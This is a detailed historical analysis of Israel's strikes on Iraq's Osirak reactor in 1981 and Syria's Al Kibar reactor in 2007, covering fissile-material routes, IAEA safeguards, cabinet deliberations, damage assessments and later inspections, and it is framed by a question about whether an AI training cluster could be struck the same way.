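# The strikes on the Osirak and Al Kibar reactors, and whether one AI training cluster could be struck the same way

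## What is a single-facility strike, and why does a reactor matter to a bomb program?

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed a nuclear research reactor at Tuwaitha, about 17 kilometers southeast of Baghdad. France had sold Iraq the reactor, known as Osirak, and French technicians were still installing it. The attack lasted less than two minutes and wrecked the reactor before it had run. Ten Iraqi soldiers and one French engineer reportedly died. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel twelve days later. Iraq did not retaliate.

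Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in northeastern Syria, at a site called Al Kibar. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new structure on top, according to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a profile of the site by the American nonproliferation group NTI. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". Syria did not retaliate, and Israel did not confirm the attack until 2018.

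### Striking one site and sparing the rest

Both attacks were single-facility strikes, meaning that they destroyed one site of a program and deliberately spared the rest of the program and the country. Such strikes are a form of counterproliferation, which is the use of force, sabotage or other coercion to stop a state from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Governments usually try other methods before bombing. The political scientist Dan Reiter describes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) how Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979, two years before the air raid on Osirak, and damaged reactor cores meant for Iraq.

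A strike on an unfinished reactor is preventive rather than preemptive. *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a preemptive attacker as one that believes the enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. The study's model case is Israel's surprise attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967. A preventive attacker expects the threat to develop later and would rather fight before the balance of power shifts. The distinction matters in law because states generally accept a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually reject a preventive one.

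Osirak does not fit the scheme neatly. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack Israel, but Israel's leaders believed they would soon lose their chance to destroy the reactor. *Striking First* describes this as a long-term threat with a closing window of opportunity. It notes that some legal scholars would permit force in that situation, though their proposal had not won wide acceptance.

Limited aims are goals that stop at a defined point, such as the destruction of one reactor, and do not extend to the victim's army, economy or regime. A government under air attack has to guess quickly what is coming next, and some of its best evidence is which targets the attacker hits and which it spares. In 1967 Israel began by devastating the Arab air forces, then seized the Sinai, the Golan Heights and the West Bank. An attacker that hits one building and spares the airfields and ministries gives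 up much of the military advantage of surprise. That would be an odd way to start a larger war, so the victim has some reason to believe the attacker doesn't intend one. The victim also still has its air force, industry and government, and retaliating would put them all at risk.

This reasoning has limits, because a long campaign can also begin with a single target, and a victim may hold its fire for reasons other than reassurance. *Striking First* points out that a target may be too weak to retaliate, regardless of the damage from the attack, and that in small operations the victim may not be sure who attacked. A strike with limited aims also tends to achieve less. According to the study, permanently removing a state's nuclear threat will generally require replacing the regime that wanted the weapons, though a smaller attack may be enough to set a program back for a time.

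### Two routes to fissile material

Whether losing one building can set back a bomb program depends on what the building supplies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress, divides the work into three stages. A state must produce fissile material, which is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. It must then build the material into a device with explosives and electronics, and fit the device to an aircraft, missile or other vehicle. Producing the material is the hardest stage and, short of a nuclear test, the most visible. The basic principles of weapon design have been public for decades.

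A bomb requires only a small amount of nuclear material. With about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make one.

The uranium route to a bomb requires enrichment but not a reactor. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238, and only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 20 percent or more in highly enriched uranium, and typically to 90 percent or more for weapons. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) explains that this is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in mass, behave almost identically.

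A bomb program that uses plutonium needs a reactor to make it, since plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) lists what this route requires, beginning with uranium deposits and a mine. A mill turns the ore, which contains less than 1 percent uranium, into a concentrate called yellowcake. One plant purifies the concentrate and another makes it into fuel elements. The program also needs the reactor itself, a plant to make the heavy water or pure graphite that slows the neutrons inside it, and a reprocessing plant. A state can buy some of this abroad, as Iraq bought its reactor and the first fuel from France.

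Inside the reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of these neutrons, then decay in two steps into plutonium-239. Operators who want plutonium for weapons remove the fuel after a short time, because longer exposure builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. The spent fuel is highly radioactive, so workers at the reprocessing plant stay behind heavy shielding and use remote-handling equipment and chemical solvents to separate the plutonium from leftover uranium and waste. This is easier than enrichment in one respect, since plutonium and uranium are different elements and react differently. Other workshops then turn the plutonium into metal and shape it. The IAEA estimates that it takes one to three months to get from spent fuel to finished metal parts, if all the plants already exist and work.

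Graphite and heavy-water reactors are better suited to making plutonium than those that use ordinary water. NTI describes Al Kibar as an alleged graphite reactor, able to produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Iraq had also wanted a graphite reactor, which according to Reiter could have supplied five to eight warheads a year. France would sell it only an ordinary-water research reactor, Osirak. How much plutonium Osirak could have produced is still disputed.

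### What a program can hide

A reactor is hard to conceal completely. It needs a building of a certain size and layout, and a way to remove a lot of heat. US intelligence officials said the builders at Al Kibar added outer walls to disguise the structure's shape. The disguise had some success. Even after the bombing, several outside experts and the IAEA's director doubted that the building had been a reactor. The agency's later finding rested partly on the building's dimensions and on the pumping equipment that brought water to the site.

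Reprocessing and enrichment are easier to hide than they once were. A report from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC, 2004) argued that small, secret plants of both kinds had become far easier to build and run than experts had said 25 years earlier. The older enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, took so much space and energy that a state could not split it among several sites. Centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes by weight, need much less of both, so a state can spread them over several sites. An attacker that finds and bombs one centrifuge hall may leave others running.

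A plutonium-producing reactor is therefore the closest thing many programs have to a bottleneck, a site they cannot do without and cannot quickly replace. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) estimated that even a small reactor with a primitive reprocessing plant would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Its discovery could also bring heavy pressure from regional rivals. But the reactor is a bottleneck only on the plutonium route. A government that loses one can still pursue a bomb through uranium enrichment if it has the money, engineers and time.

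### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes an annual cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state, decides how to check the state's declarations, carries out the checks and draws a conclusion. The US Department of Energy (2021) lists tools that include on-site inspections, bookkeeping of nuclear material, surveillance, environmental samples and seals that show tampering. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, inspectors look for declared material that has gone missing, secret production inside a declared plant, and material or activities the state never declared.

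A country could secretly produce plutonium in a declared reactor by inserting extra uranium, leaving it there to absorb neutrons and removing it between inspections. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one weapon at Osirak would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool. IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks, and French technicians were there all the time, filing daily reports. Reiter concludes that they would probably have noticed. After the raid, critics including Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, thought that safeguards would probably have failed. They worried, among other things, that Iraq could keep inspectors out on a pretext, as it had for a few months in 1980.

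Al Kibar was different because Syria had not declared it. A state under comprehensive safeguards is supposed to give the agency preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. If the state says nothing, the agency has to find the facility by other means. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that the treaty gave inspectors no "hunting license" to prove that secret plants did not exist. Since 1997 the agency has offered states an additional protocol that widens what they must report. Even where safeguards work well, they can only detect cheating, not stop a state from building up a stock of plutonium under inspection and then leaving the treaty.

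### Why attackers strike before a reactor runs

Fresh uranium fuel gives off little radiation, but once a reactor has been running, its core contains intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms, which bombs could scatter. When Iranian jets attacked Tuwaitha in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, they reportedly avoided the reactor dome because Iran feared it already held fuel. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, later defended the timing of the 1981 raid by saying that an attack on a working reactor could have spread lethal contamination as far as Baghdad. Begin probably overstated the danger. Warren Donnelly of the US Congressional Research Service found lethal exposure in the city most unlikely, although people at the site might have received some radiation. But even a small release would have been a political disaster for the attacker, which is reason enough to strike before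 a reactor starts running.

Striking before a reactor starts running also makes military sense. A reactor that has never run has made no plutonium, but once it has operated for a year or two, the owner may have moved spent fuel elsewhere. Bombing the reactor would then leave the plutonium in that fuel untouched.

An early strike may come when evidence of a weapons program is still thin. In 2008, US officials expressed high confidence that Al Kibar had been a reactor, but they were less sure that Syria meant it for weapons because they had found no reprocessing plant.

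### Three questions to ask of a strike

Three questions apply to any single-facility strike, whether the target is a reactor or a training cluster (the large group of linked AI chips a developer uses to train a model).

Whether the strike was narrow depends on who died, what else the attacker hit on the way in or out, and how much of the program remained.

A victim may choose not to retaliate because it believes the attacker's aims were limited, or because it has no good way to respond. Secrecy can also affect this decision. Non-acknowledgment is the choice by the attacker, the victim or both not to admit publicly that an attack took place or what it hit. Israel did not acknowledge its strike on Al Kibar for more than ten years.

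Destroying a reactor does not show whether a weapons program has stopped, since the government can rebuild, change its technical route or give up. *Revisiting Osirak*, a study in *International Security* that draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the 1981 attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program but also forced it onto a harder and slower route to the bomb.

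## What did Israel destroy at Osirak in 1981, and what did it leave standing?

Osirak stood inside the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center, which Iraq had been building up since the 1960s with foreign help. The Soviet Union had supplied a small research reactor, and Italian companies were adding laboratories. In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq two more reactors. Osirak, the larger, was designed to produce 40 megawatts of heat and was a version of France's Osiris research reactor at Saclay. The smaller was an Isis-type training reactor of less than one megawatt. Iraq named them Tammuz 1 and Tammuz 2, after the month in which the Baath Party had come to power.

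France also agreed to supply 72 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent, in six shipments. The contract reportedly allowed no more than two reactor loads, about 24 kilograms, in Iraq at one time. Only the first shipment, about 12.5 kilograms, had arrived by June 1981. By the IAEA's estimate, a state might make a bomb from roughly twice that amount.

Gruemm, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that French technicians would have stayed at the reactor for several years. They would have been responsible for it at first, and handed it over to Iraq only once its fuel had become highly radioactive, which would have made the fuel slower to turn into a weapon. About 150 French and Italian technicians were working at the site in June 1981, according to Kroeger (1981), in *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*,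 a dispatch for the news agency UPI.

### Six years of other methods

Israel began with diplomacy. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005), a study for a US Air Force institute, lists about a dozen Israeli approaches to France between April 1975 and January 1981. In the first, Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, went to Paris while France and Iraq were still finishing their agreement and raised it with the French president, prime minister and foreign minister. They replied that France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would behave as if it had. Later Israeli envoys asked France to replace the weapons-grade fuel with a lower-grade type called Caramel, a change the Carter administration also wanted. France answered that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had bought something else.

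Israel's appeals to other governments also failed. Italy went on with the laboratories, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, declined to intercede with the French government. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter said publicly that the United States would not impose its views on nuclear-capable states such as France. That month Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, summoned the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis. According to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, Begin begged Washington to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis warned the State Department that Israel might soon act on its own.

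By then saboteurs had bombed the reactor core in France. Days before the core was due to leave for Iraq in April 1979, they broke into the plant at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, attached explosives to the core and escaped. An organization calling itself the French Ecological Group claimed responsibility, and the French authorities never caught anyone. Suspicion fell on Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Michael Ron, an Israeli nuclear engineer, later blamed Mossad too, in a memoir covered in Shafaq News' *Seeking to thwart Iraq's nuclear program Israel bombed French warehouse, book claims* (2021).

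Accounts differ widely on how long a delay the bombing caused. Time's *Attack* puts it at two years, while the Air & Space Forces Association's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) puts it at six months. The bombing also led France to add a clause to its agreement with Iraq under which French personnel would supervise the reactor on site for ten years.

In June 1980 an attacker murdered Yahya El Mashad, an Egyptian scientist working for the Iraqi program, in a Paris hotel room. El Mashad had come to oversee delivery of the first fuel. Less than a month later someone murdered the only witness, Marie-Claude Magal. The press immediately blamed Mossad, but the French authorities were not convinced. In August three bombs exploded at SNIA Techint, the Italian company making the laboratories, and scientists and technicians on the project received threatening letters. Ford lists these incidents under Israeli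 covert action but cautions that Israel may not have been behind all of them.

Iran attacked next, on 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded. Yehoshua Saguy, Israel's chief of military intelligence, had publicly urged Iran to bomb the reactor. Two Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha while two others hit a power station and cut off Baghdad's electricity for nearly two days. According to a CIA report quoted by USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, the bombs at Tuwaitha hit "only secondary buildings". But the French and Italian technicians left Iraq, and repairs had to wait until some of them returned in February 1981. Iraq also restricted access to the site and imposed a blackout. IAEA inspectors who came in January had to check the fuel at night, using flashlights in some rooms.

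Israel hit only the reactor on 7 June 1981, but its earlier covert campaign was wider. If the usual attributions are right, Israeli agents had by then bombed a factory in France, killed a scientist in Paris and perhaps attacked a company in Italy, all in countries with which Israel was at peace. The campaign's purpose was still narrow, because every known target had some connection to the nuclear project and none belonged to Iraq's army, oil industry or government. It also achieved rather little, and after six years the reactor was still on course to start within months.

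### A divided cabinet

By October 1980 Begin wanted to bomb the reactor. Ariel Sharon, the agriculture minister, and Yitzhak Shamir, the foreign minister, agreed, as did the heads of the armed forces and the air force. Ezer Weizman, who had resigned as defense minister that year, and Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, were against it. Some skeptics preferred what the Arms Control Association calls "watchful waiting" because they did not see Osirak as an imminent threat.

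Saguy was among the skeptics. He thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon, which left time to look for a non-military solution. Begin acted on a worst-case estimate of one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records both as estimates made at the time. But the shorter one would have proved right only if the reactor had started on schedule and Iraq had got material past the French technicians and the inspectors almost at once.

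Begin was probably given an inflated figure for Iraq's weapons-grade uranium. Ford recounts that shortly after a cabinet meeting on 14 October 1980, Israel's ambassador in Washington, Ephraim Evron, told Begin that Iraq now had 30 kilograms. Begin called an emergency meeting and urged the cabinet to approve in principle destroying the reactor. Thirty kilograms would have been enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure, but the agency's inspectors had counted only about 12 kilograms when the fuel arrived that June. They found the same fuel in January 1981, and Gruemm states that France sent no more. Begin already favored military action, so the error may not have changed the outcome, but it must have made the danger look closer than it was.

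The cabinet voted 10 to 6 for the attack. According to Karl Mueller of RAND, the two sides differed mainly over how much an air strike would harm Israel politically. Opponents feared that it would derail the new peace with Egypt, alarm Arab states and damage relations with France. Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor Party, made a different objection in a secret memo to Begin, warning that "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst". The findings of *Revisiting Osirak* partly support his warning.

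Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started running, but nobody knew exactly when that would be. Mossad expected it to be running by June 1981, while French technicians later said they had been aiming for the end of the year. A US government memo published by the National Security Archive, a Washington group that obtains declassified documents, is closer to Mossad's estimate, reporting that Osirak could have been operating within weeks, but only after more fuel had arrived from France.

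The other deadline was an Israeli election. In May 1981 Begin was behind Peres in the polls, after a year in which inflation had passed 120 percent. Ford concludes that domestic politics was Begin's main reason for ordering the strike. The October 1980 vote counts against this, because by Ford's own account the election was then more than a year away, in November 1981. Begin also had a security reason to act before the election, because he expected to lose and believed that Peres would never attack the reactor.

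Begin agreed to delay the raid once, from 17 May, when Peres asked him to wait for the French presidential election. The likely winner, François Mitterrand, was a friend of Peres and had promised to remove the reactor's military potential. Once in office, Mitterrand decided that France had to honor its contract. Begin rescheduled the attack for 7 June, and on 30 June his Likud party won the Israeli election by one seat.

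### The raid and its casualties

Israeli planners considered sending commandos instead of aircraft. Ford reports that a ground raid would have required well over 200 people, and that the planners expected deaths among the commandos, the Iraqi guards and the foreign scientists. They chose an air strike partly because they expected it to kill fewer people.

On the afternoon of Sunday, 7 June, the eight F-16s took off from a base in the Sinai with F-15s as escorts. They crossed Saudi territory and met almost no resistance in Iraq. The F-16s dropped sixteen bombs in about 80 seconds, all aimed at the reactor, and every aircraft returned. Ford and the Air & Space Forces Association both count fourteen hits, while a more cautious estimate is that at least eight bombs struck the dome.

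Israel chose a Sunday because it believed the foreign technicians would have the day off. The Air & Space Forces Association says their day off was Friday, but that most had gone home by the time the bombs fell in the early evening. Kroeger reported instead that most of them did have that Sunday off. The one foreign technician killed was Damien Chaussepied, a French engineer in his twenties, and Israel later agreed to compensate his family. Estimates of the number of Iraqi soldiers killed range from zero to ten. Iraqi anti-aircraft crews caused some of the Iraqi casualties by firing low at the departing planes.

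The death toll was low because of planning and some luck. Israel tried to spare the technicians but apparently misunderstood their working week, and an attack a few hours earlier might have killed many more of them.

### What survived at Tuwaitha

That evening Saguy told American military attachés that the pilots had reported the reactor "totally destroyed", according to a cable in the State Department's *Israel Air Force Makes Long Range Strike* (1981). A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), concluded that the bombs had destroyed the containment vessel and the control room next to it, both above ground, but that many of the reactor's underground components had suffered little or no damage. The CIA thought French engineers could rebuild Osirak in one to three years.

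IAEA inspectors arrived on 18 June but could not get into the wrecked building. They returned in November, after Iraq had removed unexploded bombs, and inspected the rest of the site.

| At Tuwaitha | Condition after the raid | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak (Tammuz 1) | Containment vessel and control room destroyed, many underground parts almost undamaged | *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* |
| Tammuz 2 | Not hit | Gruemm |
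| French reactor fuel | All 39 fuel assemblies present, containing about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | Gruemm |
| Soviet research reactor | All fuel assemblies present | Gruemm |
| Natural and depleted uranium | Stores in their original condition | Gruemm |
| Italian laboratory | Undamaged | Air & Space Forces Association |

Israel Defense's *Operation Opera* seems to contradict the entry for Tammuz 2, because it says both French reactors shared one building about 100 meters long, which the attack "largely destroyed". Gruemm's account is the better evidence, because the inspectors found 38 of the 39 fuel assemblies in Tammuz 2's own pool and the last one still in a rack in the reactor hall. Much of the building may well have been in ruins even though no bomb had hit the small reactor inside it.

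The most surprising item in the table is the fuel, which survived the raid. Israel destroyed a reactor that might have made plutonium in the future, but Iraq kept all of its highly enriched uranium, the only material at Tuwaitha already enriched enough for a weapon. There was too little of it for a bomb, and the raid removed France's reason to send more.

Sparing the laboratories made more sense. Italy had contracted to build at least five at Tuwaitha, including one for radiochemistry and one for making reactor fuel. Israel worried that Iraq would use Italian equipment to extract plutonium from irradiated uranium. Gruemm observes that such facilities were useless for a weapon without plutonium, which in Iraq could only have come from Tammuz 1. As long as that was true, an attacker who destroyed the reactor had no need to bomb the laboratories.

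Iraq still had a good base for starting again, with two smaller reactors, laboratories, uranium and a trained staff. The reported dead included no Iraqi scientists. The CIA judged in 1983 that the raid had closed off Iraq's quickest ways to get fissile material until someone rebuilt the reactor, but that the wider nuclear program was "still moving forward steadily".

### The promise to strike again

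Saguy told the American attachés that the government did not plan to announce the strike at that time, and remarked that Baghdad radio had not mentioned it on the evening news. Israel announced it the next day. At a press conference in Tel Aviv on 9 June, Begin took full responsibility and called the raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best". He argued that within two to four years Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, would have had several bombs and could have brought about a second Holocaust.

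Begin also told the press conference, "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction". Six days later he said on American television that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. Ford traces it to late 1977, when Begin told the cabinet that no hostile state in the region could be allowed to threaten Israel with nuclear weapons. The public version was broader, because it covered any weapon of mass destruction and Begin presented it as binding on later prime ministers.

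Such a promise may not fit with limited aims. But Begin asked for no territory and did not call for a new government in Baghdad. The threat was also conditional, so Iraq could in principle avoid another raid by giving up the weapons. An Iraqi leader who believed Begin could conclude that the army, the oil fields and the regime were safe.

But Israel did not define where the doctrine stopped or say which buildings it would tolerate. Osirak was a declared reactor under international inspection, and Begin had ordered the strike based on a worst-case estimate that his own intelligence chief disputed. Iraq therefore could not reliably predict which future project Israel would bomb. The CIA noted that rebuilding Osirak would take longer than three years if Israel interfered again.

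There was also some doubt that Israel could keep the promise. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in the autumn of 1981 that the risks would rise each time Israel struck. Ford also expects later strikes to achieve less, because other governments learned from Osirak to harden, duplicate and hide their nuclear sites.

The doctrine limits the purpose of an attack but not its size. In 2007 Israel again bombed a single building, this time in Syria. In June 2025 it acted on the same doctrine against Iran, but sent more than 200 aircraft against about 100 sites and killed several of Iran's most senior commanders.

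## What did Israel destroy at Al Kibar in 2007, and what did it leave standing?

Al Kibar stood in a desert canyon about 900 yards from the Euphrates, far from Syria's main cities. The building housed a graphite-moderated reactor cooled by carbon dioxide. Such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so its owner can make plutonium without enriching uranium. In the usual account, which NTI summarizes, North Korea helped Syria copy the 25-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon that produced the plutonium for North Korea's weapons program.

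Unlike Osirak, Al Kibar was undeclared, and Syria took some care to hide it. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of an April briefing in which US intelligence officials presented their evidence to journalists, describes the disguise. Outer walls hid the building's shape, and the builders added a false roof and a bank of earth that blocked the view from the canyon floor. Pipes brought river water up the canyon to an underground tank, so satellite images showed no obvious cooling system.

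Syria left the reactor exposed in order to keep it hidden. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, an article for an association of former US intelligence officers, notes that Syria put no guards around the building and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby, either of which would presumably have drawn attention to it.

### How Israel and the United States found it

In December 2003 Israeli intelligence chiefs learned that Libya had a secret nuclear program, and they began to wonder what else they had missed. Two months later Mossad analysts reported that Syria had one too, though Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, was skeptical. That spring the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between Pyongyang and a place in the Syrian desert, and it passed the file to Israel.

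Syria's precautions slowed the search. General Mohammed Suleiman, the presidential adviser who reportedly ran the project, believed Israel could intercept Syrian communications, so he sent sensitive messages on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes, by motorcycle courier. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) takes this account from a book by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman. It also quotes Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, who put Israel's knowledge of the project in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100".

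By 2001, American analysts had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. By 2005, they had linked these contacts to the Deir ez-Zor region, where satellite images showed a large building near the river. Its exterior was already complete and showed no sign of a reactor.

The breakthrough came in early March 2007, when Mossad agents entered the Vienna residence of Ibrahim Othman, the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission, and copied files from his computer while he was attending an IAEA board meeting. Makovsky (2012) reports in *The Silent Strike*, a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, that the agents obtained roughly three dozen color photographs from inside the building. Some showed North Korean workers. According to Oleson, another showed Othman with Chon Chibu, a senior Yongbyon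 official whom US officials identified as the head of its fuel manufacturing plant.

The CIA compared the photographs with its own satellite images, because photographs can be faked and these came from a government that wanted action. The windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. Pictures taken during construction showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel and a pattern of tubes for control rods and fuel that closely resembled Yongbyon's. No country except North Korea had built a reactor of this type in 35 years. A CIA team set up to challenge the finding concluded that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

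Israeli commandos also got within a mile of the site that June. Makovsky says they were sent to collect soil samples and more photographs, but Oleson says the Syrians discovered them and they collected nothing convincing. The case for a reactor rested on other evidence.

Iran's part is less certain. Several accounts, including Bergman's, say Iran paid for the reactor, but neither the IAEA nor the US government has confirmed an agreement among the three countries.

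### Surer of the reactor than of the bomb

US officials were sure that Al Kibar was a reactor, but they had only medium confidence that North Korea had helped build it and low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. Yet Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told President George W. Bush that it was part of one and that the agency could think of no other use for it. No power lines ran from the building, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

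Hayden was cautious because the CIA had not found a reprocessing plant or anyone designing a warhead. The agency had dozens of photographs of the reactor, but its case for a weapons program rested on ruling out other explanations.

Low confidence in an intelligence assessment means that the evidence is thin, not that the conclusion is probably wrong. *Cloak and stagger*, a 2008 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, called the low-confidence judgment "bizarre", and it is hard to think of a peaceful reason to hide a plutonium-producing reactor in a canyon. Hayden believed the conclusion too, but he was trying to be honest about the evidence, four years after American forces had failed to find the weapons that US intelligence had reported in Iraq. The low-confidence wording would matter a great deal to Bush.

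### Exposure, an American strike or an Israeli one

Dagan showed the photographs to senior American officials in April 2007, and a small group at the White House began working out options in secret. The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike* reports that Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, wanted to reveal the reactor and press Syria through the IAEA and the United Nations to close it, while Vice President Dick Cheney favored an American strike and Elliott Abrams, a deputy national security adviser, favored an Israeli one.

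Rice feared that bombing would start a war with Syria and with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Israel's war with Hezbollah the previous summer had also shaken her faith in the Israeli military. She had negotiations with North Korea under way and an Israeli-Palestinian peace conference planned for the autumn. Others in the administration did not want a third war in the region while American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

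Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, met Bush in Washington on 19 June and urged the United States to bomb the reactor. He argued that an American strike would also warn Iran off its own nuclear program, and said Israel would act if the United States did not. On 12 July Bush decided to send an envoy to President Bashar al-Assad to demand that Syria start dismantling the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members.

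Bush wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that the agencies were unwilling to support another major operation because the administration had misused intelligence over Iraq. Makovsky's interviews suggest that Bush had little desire for a new war anyway. The low-confidence label may therefore have influenced his decision less than the memoir implies, but it would have made a strike very hard to defend in Congress.

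Olmert thought diplomacy would give Assad time to finish the reactor. Once it was running, bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. A public demand would also warn Assad, who could then bring in anti-aircraft weapons or, as Abrams put it, build a kindergarten next to the site. Yadlin's analysts thought Israel had about two months before the reactor started. American officials later said Syria could have begun operating it at any time after early August, though weeks or months of testing were likely.

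Olmert had better evidence in 2007 than Begin had in 1981. Begin acted on a worst-case estimate about a declared reactor, whereas Olmert had photographs, which the CIA had checked, of a secret one. Neither leader had proof that anyone was working on a warhead.

Some people in Israel objected too, mostly to the timing. Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in June, wanted to wait so that the army could prepare for Syrian retaliation. He argued that a careful attack soon after the reactor started would not contaminate the river. An official inquiry into the 2006 war was due to report around the end of the year, and Olmert thought Barak hoped to use it to force him out and then lead the operation himself. In 1981, too, the dispute over timing had been partly about who would be in office.

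The security cabinet approved the attack on 5 September with one abstention. By then Israeli officials feared that news of the reactor had leaked to the American press. Bush had not endorsed a strike, but he had never told Olmert to hold back, and he had promised to keep the secret.

### The raid and what it hit

Israel's planners had considered a ground attack and two kinds of air strike. They nicknamed the wider strike Fat Shkedi, after the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, and the narrower one Skinny Shkedi. The army's chief of staff recommended the narrower strike, largely because officials thought a less visible attack would make Syrian retaliation less likely.

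Four F-15s and four F-16s flew north along the Mediterranean coast and then east along the Syrian-Turkish border. Shortly before one in the morning, they dropped about 17 tons of explosives on the reactor building. All eight returned, and aircraft dropped fuel tanks over Turkey on the way home.

Israel may have attacked a Syrian military site that night as well as the reactor. Makovsky reports that the aircraft blinded Syria's air defenses with electronic jamming, and Oleson, citing *Der Spiegel*, writes that they reportedly destroyed a radar station on the way. The radar mattered to Israel only because it could have detected the aircraft. A Syrian commander had no way of knowing that and could have taken the attack for the start of a large air campaign, which usually begins with strikes on radars.

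Makovsky writes that the bombs killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. Oleson cites a report that ten of the dead were North Korean nuclear engineers. The attack on Osirak killed at most eleven people, so the raid on Al Kibar was probably at least as deadly, even though the site was remote and the attack came at night.

The bombs brought down the central reactor hall, the roof and the light outer walls, but heavily reinforced concrete structures survived inside, including the reactor vessel, the heat exchanger rooms and what was probably a spent fuel pool. On 10 October Syria blew up the remains in a large controlled demolition. According to the *Background Briefing*, this exposed the internal layout to American satellites and confirmed what the photographs had shown. Syria had buried the site by the end of October.

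Parts of Osirak had also survived, and the CIA had thought that French engineers could rebuild it. Nobody had to consider whether Al Kibar could be rebuilt from its remains, because Assad's government demolished what Israel had left standing to hide the evidence.

### What inspectors found in 2026

Syria allowed the IAEA one visit to the bombed site, in June 2008, and then kept inspectors away from related places for years. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised full access. On 17 July 2026 the government wrote to the agency about nuclear material it had found at a site Assad had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, went there with inspectors in August. He said they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, and found boxes scattered around (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was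 configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

The agency set out its findings in a confidential report on 1 September. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, with 55 tonnes in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste. The fuel had come from a fabrication plant inside Syria. Assad's government should have declared the plant, the reactor and the fuel store.

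At Al Kibar, Syrian crews had been digging up the buried remains. Inspectors visited on 29 August and found that the newly uncovered cooling system was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". The agency also confirmed that Syria had been building a gas-cooled graphite reactor, dropping the "very likely" from its 2011 finding. Grossi told reporters on 7 September that the reactor had been "almost completed", which supports what Israeli and American officials had said about the urgency in 2007.

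Graphite also survived. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Grossi's team saw large quantities in storage, left over from the same project. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited on 19 August, but they were still waiting for environmental sample results.

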